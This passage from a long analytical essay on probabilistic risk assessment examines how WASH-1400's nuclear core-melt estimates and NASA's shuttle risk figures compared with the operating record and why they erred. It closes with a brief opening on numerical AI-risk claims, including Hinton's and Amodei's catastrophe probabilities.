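The commission also accepted that the peer review had been inadequate, and promised to correct its earlier statements to Congress and the public. After that, the staff could send out WASH-1400 only with the Lewis report and the policy statement. Anyone at the agency who compared reactors with other hazards had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far too low for experience to confirm. Von Hippel had made the same point in his footnote.

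The statement contained no claim that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. Lewis said on television that the review meant only that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were".

People on both sides described the decision more simply than the commission had. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report told viewers that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. Kendall called it a repudiation of the study's central findings. John Taylor, who ran Westinghouse's reactor division, said that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would use the techniques more effectively. Kendall was right about the overall number and Taylor about the method, but neither description covers the event probabilities, which the staff could still use for comparisons.

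The withdrawal had little immediate effect on licensing decisions, because the NRC had seldom relied on the study to make them. In December 1978 its staff surveyed their uses of WASH-1400, and an NRC lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979; not the physicist), later sent the survey to a licensing appeal board. The staff had often mentioned the study but found only three uses they needed to reconsider. These concerned the licensing of the planned Clinch River reactor, a proposed safety target for scram failures, and the reliability of plants' direct-current power supplies.

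Taylor similarly said that the low estimates in Rasmussen's study had not led the industry to relax the engineering standards it used to build reactors. The industry had begun developing those standards long before the study.

But the survey covered formal decisions better than opinions. It acknowledged that most of the agency's letters about the study had not properly stated its uncertainties, and that this might have helped calm concerns that deserved more attention. In one memorandum, D. L. Basdekas argued that reliance on the study had contributed to faulty decisions and faulty statements to Congress.

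Harold Lewis opposed Kendall's call to re-examine every reactor, but he wanted the NRC to learn more from the minor incidents that plants already reported to it. He suggested that a separate body investigate them, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air accidents, so that the regulator would not be reviewing its own work. Such a body could find causes that nobody had put in a fault tree. The NRC gave its staff until 30 June 1979 to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment, but the accident at Three Mile Island happened that March.

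## WASH-1400 against the operating record

Commercial nuclear power has had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is three or four times WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a worldwide rate within the study's uncertainty band. The agreement is partly luck, because the study had not analysed any of the three accident sequences well.

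### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost the flow of water that normally carried its heat away. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators cut back the flow because they took a gauge reading to mean that the reactor had too much water and a control panel light to mean that the valve had closed. About half the core melted, though the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity.

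The Three Mile Island accident came ten weeks after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the withdrawal "had a chilling effect on the staff". The NRC's short history of the study describes probabilistic risk assessment as dead for two months until the accident revived it. WASH-1400 had named small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, and the accident involved both. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered it important for licensing reviews, new designs and choosing what to inspect.

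In 1983, Robert Bernero, who ran the NRC's risk analysis division, complained that the nuclear community "got hung up on" using PRA to show that reactors met safety goals and neglected using it to manage particular risks (quoted in Lochbaum 2000, *Failing the Grade*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists). He thought the latter use had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island. The Lewis review had criticized the NRC's priorities on similar grounds six months before the accident.

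The accident still counted against the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American reactors had run for only 400 to 500 reactor-years, so at that rate the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%. However, a calculation made on the day of an accident always makes the estimate look bad, because the count of reactor-years stops at the point least favorable to it.

WASH-1400 also left out operators' confusion about the state of the reactor. Most of the human errors in its fault trees were failures to do something, such as opening a valve. At Three Mile Island, the operators took a harmful action because they misunderstood the reactor's condition. Analysts call such an action an error of commission. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memorandum from the head of the NRC's research office, concluded that PRA could readily predict the accident's general sequence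 but did not model this kind of error well.

The error was also more likely than an ordinary slip. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an operator at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer, says his crew turned off the same kind of pumps in a similar event 18 months earlier because "we were told to do it that way". According to an article from the American Nuclear Society, the safety analysis for Three Mile Island left out very small leaks, and a stuck relief valve makes the plant behave very differently from the leaks the analysis covered.

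The American Nuclear Society's *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?* quotes the presidential commission's conclusion that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. But if two crews made the same mistake because of the same training, many other crews would probably have made it too. In that case, shared training was a source of common-cause failure across several plants.

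### Counting core melts

Benjamin and colleagues divide the three accidents by about 15,000 reactor-years and get a rate of 1 in 5,000, which is four times WASH-1400's estimate and just within its uncertainty factor of 5. If WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been correct, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

Reactors have since added thousands of years of experience without another core melt. The European Nuclear Society's *Operating experience with nuclear power plants* gives a total of 15,080 reactor-years by the end of 2012, when 437 reactors were operating. Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world*, which uses data from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists 413 at the end of 2025. With an average of 425 reactors operating between those dates, the total would have reached about 20,600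 reactor-years by the end of 2025. That lowers the observed rate to 1 accident in 6,900 reactor-years and raises the chance of three or more accidents to 9%.

The IAEA's *Reactor Years Experience, up to 31 Dec. 2004* lists 2,975 reactor-years for the United States, with 104 reactors running. The IAEA's *United States of America* (2022) lists 93 reactors. Adding 21 years of operation at between 93 and 104 reactors brings the American total to about 5,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025.

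| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Multiple of WASH-1400's estimate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World to 2012 | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 4% |
| World to 2025 | 3 | 20,600 | 1 in 6,900 | 2.9 | 9% |
| World to 2025, Fukushima as three reactors | 5 | 20,600 | 1 in 4,100 | 4.9 | 0.4% |
| World to 2025, without Chernobyl | 2 | 20,600 | 1 in 10,300 | 1.9 | 28% |
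| United States to 2025 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 22% |

WASH-1400 estimated risk per reactor, and three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the literal count is five. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five core-damage events. But the 0.4% in the table assumes that the melts were independent, and one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting five melts is right for the average rate per reactor, but counting three accidents is fairer for the significance test.

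Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction, could surge in power as its water boiled away, and had no containment building of the American kind. WASH-1400 did not claim to cover such reactors, so excluding Chernobyl gives a better test of the study. Reactors of that type make up only a few per cent of the world total, so keeping their operating years in the count changes little.

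This reasoning can go too far, because every plant differs from the others in some way. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, reports that some nuclear experts think each reactor is so distinctive that nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant. An analyst who took that view could dismiss every accident and learn nothing from the record.

The American count matches the study's subject best but is the least informative because it includes only one accident. The 90% range for the rate runs from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The count also depends on the definition of a core melt. Including Fermi 1, a small sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit where some fuel melted in 1966, would double it.

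All five rates are above 1 in 20,000, which suggests that WASH-1400 was too optimistic, but the rows reuse the same few accidents and so are not independent evidence. The 9% chance for the world to 2025 also assumes a rate of exactly 1 in 20,000. If the true rate could lie anywhere in or around the study's band, with a lognormal distribution, the chance of three or more accidents is about 22%. The record is therefore only mild evidence against the central figure, and three accidents are too few to test the Lewis group's finding that the band was too narrow.

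### Whether the study had foreseen these accidents

Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk analysts already knew about. They blame Three Mile Island mainly on poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which WASH-1400 left out of its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators made errors of commission that risk analyses at the time did not cover. On this view, known risks have caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the rate WASH-1400 estimated, and underappreciated risks caused the other two.

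Some people would also call Fukushima underappreciated, and there is a good case for this. An analyst could have identified the right sequence of failures and still been badly wrong about its probability. The earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the tsunami then flooded its emergency generators. WASH-1400 had analysed the loss of both power sources, and Peach Bottom, one of the plants it studied, is a boiling water reactor of the same general design as those that melted. But it estimated that the grid would return within hours in most cases, and it put the chance of any earthquake causing a core melt at 1 in 10 million per reactor-year.

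If Fukushima belongs with the other two, the study's known risks have so far produced no core melts, and its total roughly matches the record because its errors offset each other. The study would have overestimated the accidents it analysed and given little or no weight to the ones that occurred.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the WASH-1400 estimate. The factor of 10 comes from the world's first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years. That factor is probably too high, because the period ends at about the time of the second accident.

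### A core-melt rate from near misses

The Lewis group had recommended that the NRC analyse potentially serious incidents with WASH-1400's methods. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began the work in 1979, and Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 incident reports that plant owners filed between 1969 and 1979, studied 529 closely, and identified 169 as precursors, events that could have been part of a sequence leading to severe core damage.

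The precursor study used event trees to estimate how close each precursor had come to causing core damage. If an initial fault had occurred, the study calculated the chance that the remaining safety systems would fail. If a safety system had been out of order but no initial fault had occurred, it first estimated how likely a fault was during that time. Suppose a plant's backup cooling was unusable for a month, and its normal cooling fails once a year. The chance that the plant would need the backup that month was about 1 in 12. If its remaining defences would fail one time in 100, the event scores 1 in 1,200. Adding all the scores and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimated rate of core damage.

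Fifty-two precursors scored 1 in 1,000 or higher. Three Mile Island scored 1 because it damaged the core, and it accounted for about half the total. The other large contributions came from the Browns Ferry fire and from a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a mishap with a light bulb cut power to many instruments. The estimated rate of core damage was between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, or 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent the estimate to its licensing boards in August 1982 and warned that further review might change it.

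The parts of Minarick and Kukielka's calculation agreed with WASH-1400 much better than the total did. They found that many of their rates for initial faults and safety-system failures were within a factor of ten of the study's medians. Minogue attributed much of the remaining difference to common causes and subtle interactions between systems, which PRAs could not yet model.

William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre where they worked, urged caution in his preface. He asked whether anyone could tell if, in early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected once every 4 years or once every 100. From a simple calculation, he thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

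The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up after the accident, assembled its own reviewers, who concluded in September 1982 that the rate was thirty times too high. They argued that the event trees were too general to represent the actual equipment, that some of the precursors were irrelevant, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. Dividing the rate by thirty gives between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700.

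Some of these objections were reasonable, and Oak Ridge lowered its estimate slightly, to between 1 in 770 and 1 in 290. But INPO had also reduced the rate in two ways that were harder to justify. It added reactor-years from 1979 to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, and it assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work as expected. Those repairs are relevant to a forecast for the 1980s, but not to an estimate of the risk in the 1970s.

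Minogue compared the revised estimate with the PRAs that analysts had published for individual plants, which averaged about 1 in 3,300. He considered the two "not inconsistent" if Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out, on the assumption that the industry had fixed their causes. The industry had made the same argument about the relays at Kahl, and the argument has the same weakness here. The plant studies also gave little support to WASH-1400, because their average was six times its figure.

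Oak Ridge next examined about 8,200 reports from 1980 and 1981. Only eight events scored above 1 in 1,000, and the preliminary rate was about 1 in 4,000. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* reports that most types of fault had become less frequent, though some decreases could have been due to chance. The scoring also involved debatable choices. The partial scram failure at Browns Ferry in 1980 scored only about 3 in 10,000, mainly because the system had worked properly shortly before.

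### Later estimates of melts and releases

In 1990 the NRC completed NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that included Surry and Peach Bottom, the two in WASH-1400. NUREG-1150 estimated the mean rate of core damage from faults inside the plant at about 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year for Surry and 1 in 220,000 for Peach Bottom. WASH-1400 had estimated 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 34,000. Those earlier figures were mostly medians, which are lower than means in this kind of estimate, so comparing means with means would show a larger reduction in the estimates.

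NUREG-1150 also gave fires a much larger role. At Peach Bottom it put the rate from fires at about 1 in 50,000, more than four times the rate from all internal faults together. Adding the two gives about 1 in 41,000, close to WASH-1400's total for the plant. NUREG-1150 therefore reached a similar number for largely different reasons, and including its earthquake estimates would raise the total further.

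There is better evidence that WASH-1400 overstated how much radioactivity would escape. It estimated that an accident that burst the containment building would release half the core's caesium. The NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, published in 2012, used detailed computer models of selected accidents at Surry and Peach Bottom. The models indicated that releases would start later than earlier studies had assumed and contain at most a few per cent of the caesium, and that the risk of early deaths was close to zero. Because the analyses covered only selected accidents, they do not rule out a larger release from a rarer one.

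The accidents at American-designed reactors also released only a small share of the caesium in the cores. Hardly any escaped at Three Mile Island, and estimates of the release to the air at Fukushima are a few per cent of what the three reactors held. The Soviet-designed reactor at Chernobyl released roughly a third. WASH-1400 may therefore have underestimated how often cores melt and overestimated the deaths that would follow, and correcting both errors might give a lower risk of death than the study did. Accidents also do harm that death estimates leave out, as when Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes.

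### The case that PRA is too optimistic

Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer, argued in 2000 that plant owners' risk studies contradicted the plants' own records. The studies assumed that plants met every safety requirement, but owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that plant designs were sound, although owners had reported hundreds of design problems. Finally, they assumed that the steel vessel around the core would not fail, even though damage to such a vessel had helped close the Yankee Rowe plant. These discrepancies give reason to expect that the risk estimates were too low. The number of violations can't show how far too low, because violations differ greatly in seriousness and the failure data already include some of their effects.

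His comparison of similar plants is more damaging. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built to the same standard design, but some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway, according to the owners' studies. The calculated risk at Watts Bar in Tennessee was initially 13 times that at Sequoyah, which had the same design and owner, and later calculations cut the difference to a factor of two. Differences in equipment or operation might explain some of this. But if analysts' choices could change a result by a factor of 13, the uncertainty from those choices alone could exceed WASH-1400's factor of 5.

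Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, make a mathematical objection. A PRA usually multiplies the rate of initial faults by the share of time that the plant's protection is unavailable. Their analysis shows that the full expression has another term:

core-damage rate = (average fault rate × average unavailability) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if faults are more frequent while the protection is down. Suppose a plant's protection is down 1% of the time. Faults occur once a year while it works, but three times a year while it is down, because technicians repairing it disturb other equipment. Multiplying the average fault rate by 1% gives about one core melt in 98 years, but the true rate is about one in 33 years.

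Wortman and colleagues focus on cases where the state of the protection changes the chance of a later fault. They argue that plants cannot collect enough data to measure this link, that leaving it out makes estimates too low, and that regulators should stop relying on core-damage rates. WASH-1400 allowed for some dependence in the other direction, where a fault affects the protection, as in its power-cut sequence.

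The multiplication does need an assumption that analysts seldom check, but the equation does not determine the size or sign of the missing covariance term. If staff take equipment out of service only in quiet periods, the covariance is negative and the usual method overstates the risk. An uncertain bias also matters less when comparing two repairs at one plant than when quoting the plant's total risk.

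Other critics start from accident records. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* uses 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009, because the worst accidents are too rare to analyse alone. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* uses a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies based only on the official international severity scale. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, but predicting large accidents from small ones requires assuming that both follow the same pattern. An event like Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled several reactors, might not fit that pattern.

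### The case that plants improved

An average over fifty years may overstate the risk of today's reactors, because after Three Mile Island American plants made their backup feedwater systems more reliable, improved procedures and changed how they trained operators. The lower precursor rate for 1980 and 1981 is consistent with a fall in risk, though it covers only two years.

The longer American record is stronger evidence. US reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt. At the lower end of Oak Ridge's revised rate, 1 in 770 per reactor-year, they should have had about six melts, and the chance of having none would have been 0.3%. Either the plants became much safer or the precursor method had overstated their earlier risk, and the accident record alone cannot show which. It also cannot confirm that the risk today is very low, because 4,500 reactor-years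 without a melt rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,500, by the 3/*n* rule.

Worldwide, two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the roughly 16,600 since, and the later rate is close to WASH-1400's estimate. If the risk had never changed, the chance of at least two of the three falling in the early period would have been about 10%. A fall in risk is therefore plausible but not well established. If the risk did fall, the improvement still did not prevent Fukushima, where the generators flooded, a failure that had little to do with the lessons of Three Mile Island.

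## Why the estimates were too low or too certain

NASA lost one shuttle for every 68 flights, so its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 1,500. WASH-1400's estimate of the core-melt rate was too low by a factor of perhaps three or four. Rasmussen's team calculated that rate from failure data, which limited the size of the team's mistakes, and some of those mistakes offset each other. NASA's managers gave their figure without calculating it, so there was no similar limit on how wrong it could be.

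### Causes of error in the two cases

| Cause of error | Shuttle | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards left out | Debris, in the 1998 assessment | Harmful actions by confused operators; fires |
| Independence wrongly assumed | Accident sequences with shared events, in the 1998 assessment | General Electric's scram figure; WASH-1400 in part |
| Base rate set aside | The record of earlier solid rockets | The relay failure at Kahl, in the industry's scram estimate |
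| Goal reported as an estimate | Silveira's testimony to Congress | No clear case in WASH-1400 |
| Success taken as proof | Eroded seals and foam strikes | The accident-free record, which WASH-1400 slightly overstated as evidence |
| Need for a reassuring answer | The promise of airliner safety | The Atomic Energy Commission's hopes for the study; the executive summary |

Some of these causes can produce much larger errors than others. Leaving out debris probably made the 1998 shuttle estimate nearly three times too low. Setting aside the rocket record led to a far larger error, because it let NASA cut its estimate of a booster's failure rate by a factor of about 1,700. A false assumption of independence can produce even larger errors, since the analyst multiplies by another small number for every backup. General Electric's first scram figure was too low by a factor of more than 100 billion,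 and no plausible mistake about a single relay could have produced an error that large. WASH-1400 avoided errors on this scale because it looked for shared causes, even if it handled some of them crudely.

The Johnson Space Center got its figure of 1 in 100,000 from a table that assigned a number to the word "remote". The table would have given the same figure before the first flight, so past success doesn't explain the estimate, though it does explain why people kept believing the shuttle was safe.

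Pressure for a reassuring answer is the hardest cause to prove. NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission both wanted low numbers, but that does not show that anyone changed a calculation. The commission's regulatory staff thought the core-melt rate in WASH-1400 was too high, so the study team had not just picked the lowest figure it could defend. The pressure is easier to see at NASA, where officials rejected an alarming estimate for Apollo but accepted 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle without a derivation.

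Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the same habits distort cost estimates. NASA's inspector general blamed the agency's overruns partly on a "culture of over-optimism", and the shuttle programme cost 4.6 times what NASA had expected in 1970, after adjusting for inflation. Cost overruns become apparent during a project, but people may not notice for decades that they have underestimated the risk of a rare accident.

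### How much risk a detailed assessment misses

An underappreciated risk is a hazard that is unknown, or known but given too little weight, when analysts make their estimate. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much such risks add:

multiplier = total risk ÷ risk that a detailed assessment would have found

They put the multiplier at about 5 for the shuttle just before Challenger's last flight, and at 4 to 10 for reactors in 1975.

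The shuttle figure starts from Hamlin's reconstruction, which lists the main ways of losing the crew on the first flight and gives a total risk of 1 in 12. Benjamin edited the list as if neither accident had happened, replacing the values for launch debris and the solid rocket motors with those from the end of the programme, 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500. This lowered the total to 1 in 42, so the reconstructed risk was about 3.5 times the edited one. The same procedure gives a ratio of 5 before Challenger's last flight and 3 before the 87th flight.

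The substituted values are for boosters and a fuel tank that NASA had improved because of the accidents, so the calculation assumes that analysts in early 1986 would have rated the old booster as safe as its replacement. They might have rated it less safe, since Teledyne had already used the rocket record to estimate that a booster would fail on 1 flight in 35. With that value, the hypothetical assessment rises from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 21, and the multiplier drops from 5 to about 2.

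The multiplier also depends on the reconstructed total of 1 in 10, which is a model's output. A true risk of 1 in 25 fits the first 25 flights better. If that was the risk, and the hypothetical assessment would still have found 1 in 50, the multiplier is again 2.

For reactors, Benjamin and his co-authors compared a published study with real accidents. The factor of 4 is based on all three core-melt accidents. The factor of 10 is based on the first two, and it is inflated because the period it covers ends at about the time of the second. The factor of 4 is also uncertain, because with only three accidents its 90% range runs from about 1 to 10.

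The same researchers looked at older rockets, for which nobody had done a PRA, and inferred the known risks from the flight record. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, their curve for all risks starts at a 72% chance of failure and their curve for known risks at 7.3%, which gives a multiplier of 10. The multiplier was 3 for the American Atlas. For Delta it was 1, because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor, Thor. These multipliers mostly show how much a rocket improved. They are poor evidence of what an analyst would have missed, because nobody knows which risks a PRA of the first Soyuz would have included.

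From this evidence Benjamin and colleagues drew up guidelines for new systems:

| Suggested multiplier | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights or cycles, and the risk has levelled off | The shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
| 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | Delta's first 75 flights |
| 3 | Moderate time pressure, with cost given at least as much weight as safety | Atlas's first 75 flights |
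| 5 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost given at least as much weight as safety | The shuttle's first 75 flights; reactors |
| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, new technology, cost well ahead of safety | The first 75 flights of Molniya and Soyuz |

If a project has a limit of 1 in 30, as NASA's moon landings do, and a multiplier of 5, its calculated risk would have to be below 1 in 150. This is a sensible precaution, though the gradations in the table are finer than the evidence supports. For example, the guideline multiplier for a project like Delta is 2, but Delta's early record gave a multiplier of 1.

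The multipliers apply only to a full assessment whose results are consistent with the record of similar systems. Multiplying the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 by 5 would have given 1 in 20,000, still about 300 times too low.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A multiplier corrects an assessment that is roughly sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that the assessment is simply wrong. They were writing about fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for which physicists had calculated extremely small probabilities. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

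P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation provides only P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound.

Take a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 10 chance of happening:

(0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

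The overall probability is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of disaster if the argument fails:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

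P(X | not A) is a guess, as Ord and colleagues concede. They say people have very little idea what value to give it for colliders, so the formula can't turn a doubtful estimate into a reliable one. But keeping the figure of one in a million also requires guessing that the chance of disaster would be well under 1 in 1,000 even if the argument were wrong. Anyone who believes that should be able to give a reason that does not depend on the argument.

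A base rate can supply the estimate to use if an argument is wrong. If NASA's case for its boosters was wrong, a reasonable fallback was the lower of Feynman's two adjusted rates, 1 in 50 per flight. Someone who gave NASA's case a 90% chance of being right should still have put the risk at about 1 in 500, or 200 times the managers' figure. The adjustment matters most for extremely low estimates, so it changes WASH-1400's much less. With a 10% chance that the study was wrong, and a fallback of one core melt per 2,000 reactor-years, the amount of experience it cited, the rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 10,500 per reactor-year.

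Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite research that found journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. The researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can contain serious errors without being retracted, so these rates probably understate how often papers are wrong. But medical papers may be more error-prone than physics papers.

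Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but they also examine an earlier safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York state. That argument had about 30 steps, and its conclusion was that the chance of one kind of catastrophe was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

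After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below 1 in a trillion per year. An argument can therefore be unsound while its conclusion is roughly right, so P(X | not A) is sometimes very small.

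*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, quotes a more extreme figure. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. At that level, the calculated part of the formula is irrelevant, and the whole risk comes from the chance of a mistake.

Lewis and colleagues had described a similar calculation in 1978, in their review of WASH-1400. An analyst takes each possible model of a system, multiplies the failure probability it gives by the chance that the model is right, and adds up the results. This works only if the list of models is complete, but no one can list accidents that everyone has overlooked. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg put all the missing models into a single term, "not A". This makes their formula complete, but the term is very hard to estimate.

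Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate. WASH-1400's reviewers could not tell whether its core-melt rate was too high or too low, so distrusting the study was not in itself a reason to think reactors were more dangerous. Doubt about an estimate of one in a billion is more likely to raise it, because the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher.

A second argument reduces the doubt if it does not share the assumptions of the first. Mangano and his co-author argued that any black holes the collider made would quickly decay, and that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. They also showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. NASA's only argument for its boosters was its own review of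 the design.

### Errors towards pessimism

Some errors made a system look more dangerous than it was. General Electric's Apollo estimate was far too pessimistic, and WASH-1400 probably overstated how much radioactivity would escape from a damaged reactor. The later record does not support EPRI's view that the study's core-melt rate was also far too high.

Pessimistic assumptions compound in a calculation, much as false assumptions of independence do. An analyst who doubles each of five uncertain factors to be safe, then multiplies them together, gets a result 32 times too high. Each choice looks prudent, and critics are less likely to object than if the analyst had halved the factors. But the exaggeration can still do harm. Apollo's managers saw one absurdly high risk estimate and concluded that the method was useless, which left their successors without a check on the shuttle.

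### The problem of famous failures

These two cases can show how risk estimates go wrong, but they can't show how often that happens. People remember the shuttle figure of 1 in 100,000 because two crews died. If NASA had flown all 135 missions without a loss, few people would have asked where the figure came from. WASH-1400 is a somewhat fairer case because it was already famous as the first full PRA before any commercial reactor's core had melted.

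The broader research has the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues found human error behind most of the 54 failures and other incidents they reviewed, but they did not review successful missions. If people make similar mistakes on successful missions, counting those mistakes would predict little. Their method gave a failure probability of 4.5% for the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, and the actual rate was 6.7%. The two figures are close, but the scores for individual causes often did not match what had gone wrong, so the agreement may be luck.

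Benjamin and colleagues measured a rocket's early risk by counting the launches it took to reach ten failures. Only 6 of the 19 launch systems in their data had failed ten times by 1999, and they analysed three of those. Two of the three, Atlas and the Molniya and Soyuz family, each failed in 3 of their first 5 launches. Titan, Kosmos and Proton, which they did not analyse, each failed in only 1 of their first 5.

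Their wider data give a less selective comparison. Across the 15 systems that flew at least five times, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches by the 19 systems, a difference of a factor of 4. They attribute a factor of roughly 2 to ordinary improvement in known risks, which leaves a factor of about 2 for underappreciated risks. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the 7% includes the early failures.

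For its precursor study, Oak Ridge screened thousands of routine reports from plant owners, which gave it a better sample than starting from known disasters would have. But one accident, Three Mile Island, still dominated the result.

### Whether a poor number is better than none

NASA refused to calculate the risk, but its managers still used a figure of 1 in 100,000, which nobody could check because no calculation supported it. Wiggins, by contrast, wrote down failure rates for the boosters, so Teledyne's analysts could compare them with the launch record and object. WASH-1400's reviewers could likewise identify the control-rod calculation as a mistake because the study team had published it.

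Calculations also help people decide what to fix. WASH-1400 found a weak pair of valves at Surry, and Lewis and colleagues noted that by 1978 the industry had dealt with the problem wherever other reactors shared it. The tile study showed NASA which tiles to check first. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how managers first used the shuttle's risk model to judge proposed upgrades, and later consulted it in pre-launch reviews, in decisions during missions, and when deciding whether to fly to the Hubble Space Telescope.

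Comparing hazards can be useful even when the estimate of total risk is wrong, because an error that affects every hazard equally doesn't change their ranking. PRAs have often ranked hazards more accurately than they estimated the total risk. WASH-1400, for example, drew attention to small leaks and human error before the Three Mile Island accident.

But a ranking fails when the analyst badly underrates a particular hazard. In the reconstruction of the first shuttle flight, launch debris and the solid rocket motors made up nearly three-quarters of the risk. In the version edited to represent what analysts would have found before the accidents, they made up about 7%. An engineer who followed that ranking would have spent most of the effort on other hazards.

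The main argument against giving a number is that people repeat it without mentioning its uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues found that some people had misused WASH-1400 to judge whether the risk from reactors was acceptable, and that others had quoted its totals without realising how uncertain they were. A formal method can make this worse by making a bad estimate look authoritative. NASA's 1998 figure of 1 in 234 came from a computer model, which made it harder to dismiss than a manager's guess.

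This is a good reason not to publish a single figure alone, but a weak reason not to calculate at all. When data are thin, Lewis and colleagues preferred an upper and a lower limit to a single estimate, if the limits were close enough together to be useful. A regulator can learn very little from limits of one in a trillion and one in a million, as in the control-rod calculation. For the shuttle's boosters, a range of 1 in 20 to 1 in 500 per flight would have been crude, but enough to reject the figure of 1 in 100,000. Where analysts cannot defend even a range, the reviewers advised them to map the possible accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" the rest.

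## Numerical risk claims about AI systems

People state the size of AI risks in four ways. Individuals and survey respondents give a probability of catastrophe. Developers rate their own models in words such as "low". Analysts build formal risk models, and researchers and regulators propose tolerances taken from industries such as aviation. There is no record like the shuttle's 135 flights to test any of these claims against, but a reader can check how each one was produced and whether it repeats an error from the shuttle or reactor estimates.

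### Personal and surveyed probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton's figure is a failure probability because he specified an event and a period. Amodei specified neither, so two people could accept his 25% with very different events in mind.

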